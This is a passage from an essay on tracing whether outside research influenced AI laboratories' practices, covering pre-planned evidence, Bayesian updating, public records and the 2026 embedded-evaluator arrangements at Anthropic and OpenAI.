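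A pledge to pause and an actual pause are also different outcomes. In August 2026, after the break-ins, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training, although it had dropped the pledge six months earlier. An investigator who treated the written pledge as a measure of the company's behavior would not have expected that pause.

The same check applies to every company in the chain. In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development or add other protections. Under the 2026 version of its policy, the company can also accept a model's security as adequate if that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google DeepMind still uses thresholds, but its response when a model crosses one now depends partly on what its competitors do.

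Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, which makes this kind of checking fairly easy. It also posts marked-up comparisons for several minor revisions but not for the February rewrite, so an investigator has to compare the texts from before and after it directly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April 2 and July 8, 2026.

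## Planning the tests before a change happens

Unlike historians, who have to work with whatever records people happened to keep, people who design a program can decide at the start what evidence would show that it is working and collect that evidence as they go. A research group that hopes to change a laboratory's training can do the same. When the outside group published its paper on the training signal in March, it could have asked the laboratory about its plans, saved its own correspondence and written down what it expected to happen. A year later, some of the messages would be gone and everyone involved would know the outcome.

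### How indicators go wrong

The group may pick poor indicators, because effects are hard to measure and managers often count their own activity instead. A research group might report how many briefings it gave to laboratory staff. It would have given the same number whether or not anybody acted on them, so the count has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A request from the laboratory's engineers for the group's test prompts is better evidence, since engineers who plan to ignore a paper rarely ask for its data.

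The other danger is gaming. If a funder rewards citations in system cards, the group will ask its friends at the laboratory for one, which weakens the citation as evidence even if nobody lies. Suppose that asking raises the chance of a citation from 0.40 to 0.60 if the paper contributed, and from 0.04 to 0.30 if it did not. The probability that the paper contributed then rises from 0.50 to 0.91 after an unprompted citation, but only to 0.67 if the group is known to ask for citations.

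The best protection is an indicator that the group cannot produce unless the paper is having the effect it claims. The group can ask for a citation, but it can't make the laboratory repeat an experiment. However, very specific indicators may no longer fit if the group changes its strategy. If the group planned to persuade the training team and learns in May that a large customer has more influence, it should go to the customer, even if none of its indicators mention customers. The plan should therefore allow changes, as long as the group dates and explains each one.

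### What to write down at publication

The political scientists Ricks and Liu advise investigators to finish five steps before collecting any data: state the hypotheses, set out a timeline, draw a graph of the choices that led to the outcome, name the alternative at each choice, and work out what would have followed from it. If there was no plausible alternative at some point, tracing that step adds little. For the research group in March, most of the timeline is still in the future and consists of occasions when the laboratory could act, such as the next training run, the June release and the July review.

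The group then writes its contribution claim and the rivals. Laboratory staff and journalists will suggest some rivals. Others come from the standard list of things that mislead evaluators:

- An outside event, such as a break-in, may force the change.
- Models may outgrow the fault as they become more capable.
- The laboratory may start to report something it has done for years, so that an old practice looks new.
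- The group may have approached the laboratory that was already most sympathetic.

The group then lists the evidence it would expect under each explanation. Befani describes two opposing theories in the evaluation of a British program that used an auction to prepare firms for the main electricity capacity market. One was that the auction had helped to bring in more or cheaper capacity, and the other was that it had made no difference. The evaluators listed what firms would say in interviews if each theory were true. They rated a firm's statement that it would have invested anyway as doubly decisive evidence for "no difference". That rating seems generous, and it would be more so at a laboratory, where a manager may say "we were going to drop it anyway" because she dislikes being corrected.

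A short plan for the training signal might look like this. All the probabilities are invented and are conditional on the laboratory having dropped the signal by the end of the year.

| | The paper contributed | Cost alone | The laboratory's own discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Engineers ask the group for its test prompts | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Orders to the contractor that supplies human graders fall before March | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
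| The laboratory says, before it sees the draft, that it plans to drop the signal | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If the engineers ask for the prompts and the group considers only that, its confidence that the paper contributed rises from 0.20 to 0.55. If it also checks the other two items and finds neither, and if the three are independent, its confidence rises to 0.74. A group that had listed only the evidence it hoped for would not have checked the other two, and its confidence would have stayed at 0.55.

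Evaluators using contribution tracing are already expected to debate probabilities before they see the evidence. A group that does this at publication doesn't yet know whether the laboratory will act, so it has less reason to bias its estimates. Several people should estimate separately, and many will find it easier to estimate the ratio between an item's probabilities under two explanations than to estimate each probability. The group can base its prior on its own record, such as two of its last twenty papers having led to a change. It can also leave a dated copy of the plan with its funder. After a few dozen predictions, it can check whether evidence it rated at 0.30 appeared about three times in ten.

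The plan should not stop investigators from using evidence that nobody predicted. A doctor who gets a surprising test result can check the diagnosis by ordering a different test on the same patient. Likewise, an investigator who finds a new explanation can work out what else it implies about the case and look for that.

### Collecting evidence as events unfold

The group needs a dated log of its contacts with the laboratory. METR's (2025) review of how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models is a useful example, since it goes through METR's recommendations and OpenAI's responses. METR had asked for clear criteria for rating a model's capability as "High", and it recorded that OpenAI published none and described "a holistic process" instead. It also recorded that, as a result of its recommendation, OpenAI explained what the ProtocolQA benchmark measured that OpenAI's other benchmarks could not. "As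 a result" is METR's own judgment of its influence, but the record is more believable because it includes a request that failed.

A log like this should record which draft went to whom, including messages that got no reply. The group can also make its work easier to trace. If its test set has an arbitrary number of prompts, such as 137, and the laboratory later reports results on 137 prompts, there is little doubt that the prompts came from the group.

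Evaluators should ask the laboratory what it is already planning before it sees the findings. Afterward, staff may remember vague ideas as plans, or exaggerate their plans to avoid looking careless. Asking about five signals at once avoids revealing which one the paper criticizes. If the laboratory won't share its plans, it may still agree to leave a dated yes-or-no answer with a third party.

Interviews should include people who have no stake in who gets credit for the change. In the study of deforestation in the Amazon, Brazil's environment ministry had publicly said that Boi Pirata, its operation against illegal ranching, was the first to seize cattle. The evaluators treated this claim largely as a straw in the wind, because the ministry might want the credit. They gave more weight to press reports that several ranchers had moved their cattle out during the operation.

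For the training signal, the grading contractor would know when the laboratory's orders fell and would have no stake in the reason. An engineer who has left the industry would also be a good source. Even honest staff see only part of a decision, since the safety team hears the safety reasons and the finance office hears about the cost.

The group also needs a rule for when to stop collecting evidence. Bennett and Checkel suggest following each stream of evidence until it becomes repetitive. Another rule depends on the decision the answer will inform. Suppose a funder will renew a grant if confidence in the claim is at least 0.70, and confidence is now 0.90. If the most unfavorable remaining evidence could only halve the odds, confidence would still be 0.82, so the group can stop. Claims that would be surprising if true, or have serious consequences if wrong, justify a longer search.

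The group should also set a date by which the change must happen to count. Otherwise, some laboratory will eventually do something that resembles the paper's advice, and the group could mistake it for the predicted change. But Project Hindsight showed that a short window can miss the effects of slow research, so the group should list later changes separately rather than discard them.

### The records that other people keep

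| Record | Who writes it, and why | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's staff, to inform customers and answer critics at a release | The latest date by which a practice had begun, and whether the developer credits outside work |
| Safety framework and its change log | The developer's policy staff, to state commitments and comply with the law | When the wording changed, and sometimes why |
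| Staff statements | Individuals, to explain a decision, recruit people, or claim or refuse credit | Steps in a decision, especially if they spoke before anyone was arguing about credit |
| Legislative files | Legislators, their staff and lobbyists, to pass, change or stop a bill | Whose text came first, and who asked for it |
| Court filings | The parties to a case, to win it | What a company knew and when, if the filings include internal documents |
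| Evidence to parliaments | Witnesses, to persuade a committee | What a witness claimed on a certain date |
| Disclosures required by law | Developers, because they have to | Whether a practice is in force, and the official reason for changing it |

System cards can leave out what outside testers found. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A finding may be missing because it didn't meet that condition, or because OpenAI acted on it. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, so it could remove a fault they found before release, and the card for the finished model might never mention it.

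Companies also disclose much more about some subjects than others. Stanford CRFM, a research center that scores developers on transparency, notes in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* that OpenAI names its web crawler but not its five largest public data sources. A group whose paper criticized one of those sources therefore learns nothing from OpenAI's silence about it.

Legal disclosures are useful because a company can't skip them when they are inconvenient. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. A company writes this justification with regulators in mind and gives reasons it can defend, so leaving out a paper is only weak evidence that the paper had no influence, while an unexpected mention would be stronger evidence that it did. The EU's arrangements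 are less useful to outsiders because developers send its AI Office fuller reports than they publish.

For a law, the useful files are the successive versions of the bill, the committee analyses and the letters from people who wanted changes. A letter proposing a threshold is good evidence of influence if the threshold first appears in the next version of the bill. It is much weaker evidence if the sponsor's office asked for the letter after settling the wording, and the public file may not show whether that happened.

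Lawsuits can bring out documents that nobody would have volunteered. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The complaint is poor evidence of the company's motives, because a prosecutor describes a company in the worst light. But a state that wants to show that a company knew of a danger early has a strong reason to publish any memo that proves it. Such a memo could also show that the laboratory had found a fault before an outside paper did.

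Parliamentary witnesses are also trying to persuade, but committee members can ask them what they mean. Nobody had the chance to ask Anthropic what it meant by its ambiguous sentence to the British government about the motivation for its policy.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. This matters for process tracing because the evaluators may see dated code, plans and test results that no journalist or funder could. Their contracts determine how much of this they can share with others.

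On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work with "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table lists the clearest terms for three of these arrangements.

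| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with about the same access as the company's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | METR publishes without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
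| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, with selected models and staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, which can include what staff said only with an attestation or independent proof |

This account of the terms for Apollo's reports comes from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the program but judged that it fell short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Other critics agreed. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.

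In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The lack of access to Slack messages is a serious loss for process tracing.

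The evaluators are also there to judge risk, not to find out whose idea a safeguard was. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes Transluce's six-week assessment of whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behavior such as deception. Transluce's report might show that a practice is in use, but it probably won't explain why the practice began unless somebody asks Transluce to look into that.

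Published reports may also leave things out. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters account of the METR and Redwood Research investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but also that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

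Anthropic heavily redacted another METR report, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

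The new arrangements can also mislead an investigator about dates. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A fix may then become public before the finding that caused it, and an investigator who carelessly applies a hoop test to those dates would reject the assessor's influence. Assessors also introduce a new rival explanation, because from late 2026 a laboratory that changes its training after reading a paper may also have had an on-site evaluator recommending the same change. METR helped shape Anthropic's first safety policy, so its staff are not neutral witnesses to what influenced that policy.

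### When the missing record may be secret

A missing record counts against a claim only if the investigator could probably have seen it had it existed. Suppose, as in the earlier hoop test, that a record of the training team discussing the fault has a 0.95 chance of existing if the paper contributed and a 0.60 chance if it did not, and that the prior is 0.50. An investigator who can read everything and finds no such record should lower her confidence in the claim to 0.11.

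An outsider might have only a 20 percent chance of seeing the record if it exists. Her chance of finding it is then 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 if the claim is true and 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 if it is false. Her chances of finding nothing are 0.81 and 0.88, which are so close that finding nothing lowers her confidence only to 0.48.

| Chance of seeing the record if it exists | Confidence if she finds it | Confidence if she does not |
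|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 90 percent | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 50 percent | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 20 percent | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Secrecy does not change the middle column, because it reduces the chance of finding the record by the same proportion whether the claim is true or false. It quickly makes the last column much less informative. Even if the record could exist only when the claim is true, failing to find it at 20 percent visibility would still leave confidence at 0.45.

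Looking for more records may not help. Suppose there are three of this kind, independent except that a single decision by the laboratory's lawyers opens or closes the whole archive. If the outsider finds none of the three, her confidence should be 0.496, which is higher than if she had looked for only one and failed to find it. This is because finding none of them is what she would expect if the archive were closed.

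The middle column also assumes that secrecy is equally strict whether or not the claim is true. A laboratory that dropped the signal to save money might want to show outsiders that its engineers had worried about safety. If it would release the record 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a laboratory that had acted on the paper, the chance of seeing the record would be 0.24 if the claim is false and 0.19 if it is true. Seeing the record would then slightly lower confidence in the claim, to 0.44. Investigators should therefore ask how a record became public as well as what is in it.

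Likewise, a laboratory's refusal to say what it had planned before March is evidence if the laboratory usually answers other questions about its training, but not if it refuses them all.

A research group can improve its chances of getting an answer by asking an embedded evaluator only whether the record exists and what its date is, which reveals no trade secret. If the evaluator would find and report an existing record 80 percent of the time, then a report that there is none would lower confidence to 0.32. She has to say that she looked, however. If her published report doesn't mention the record, the company may also have removed that part, so the group should get her agreement, before she starts, to mark any redactions.
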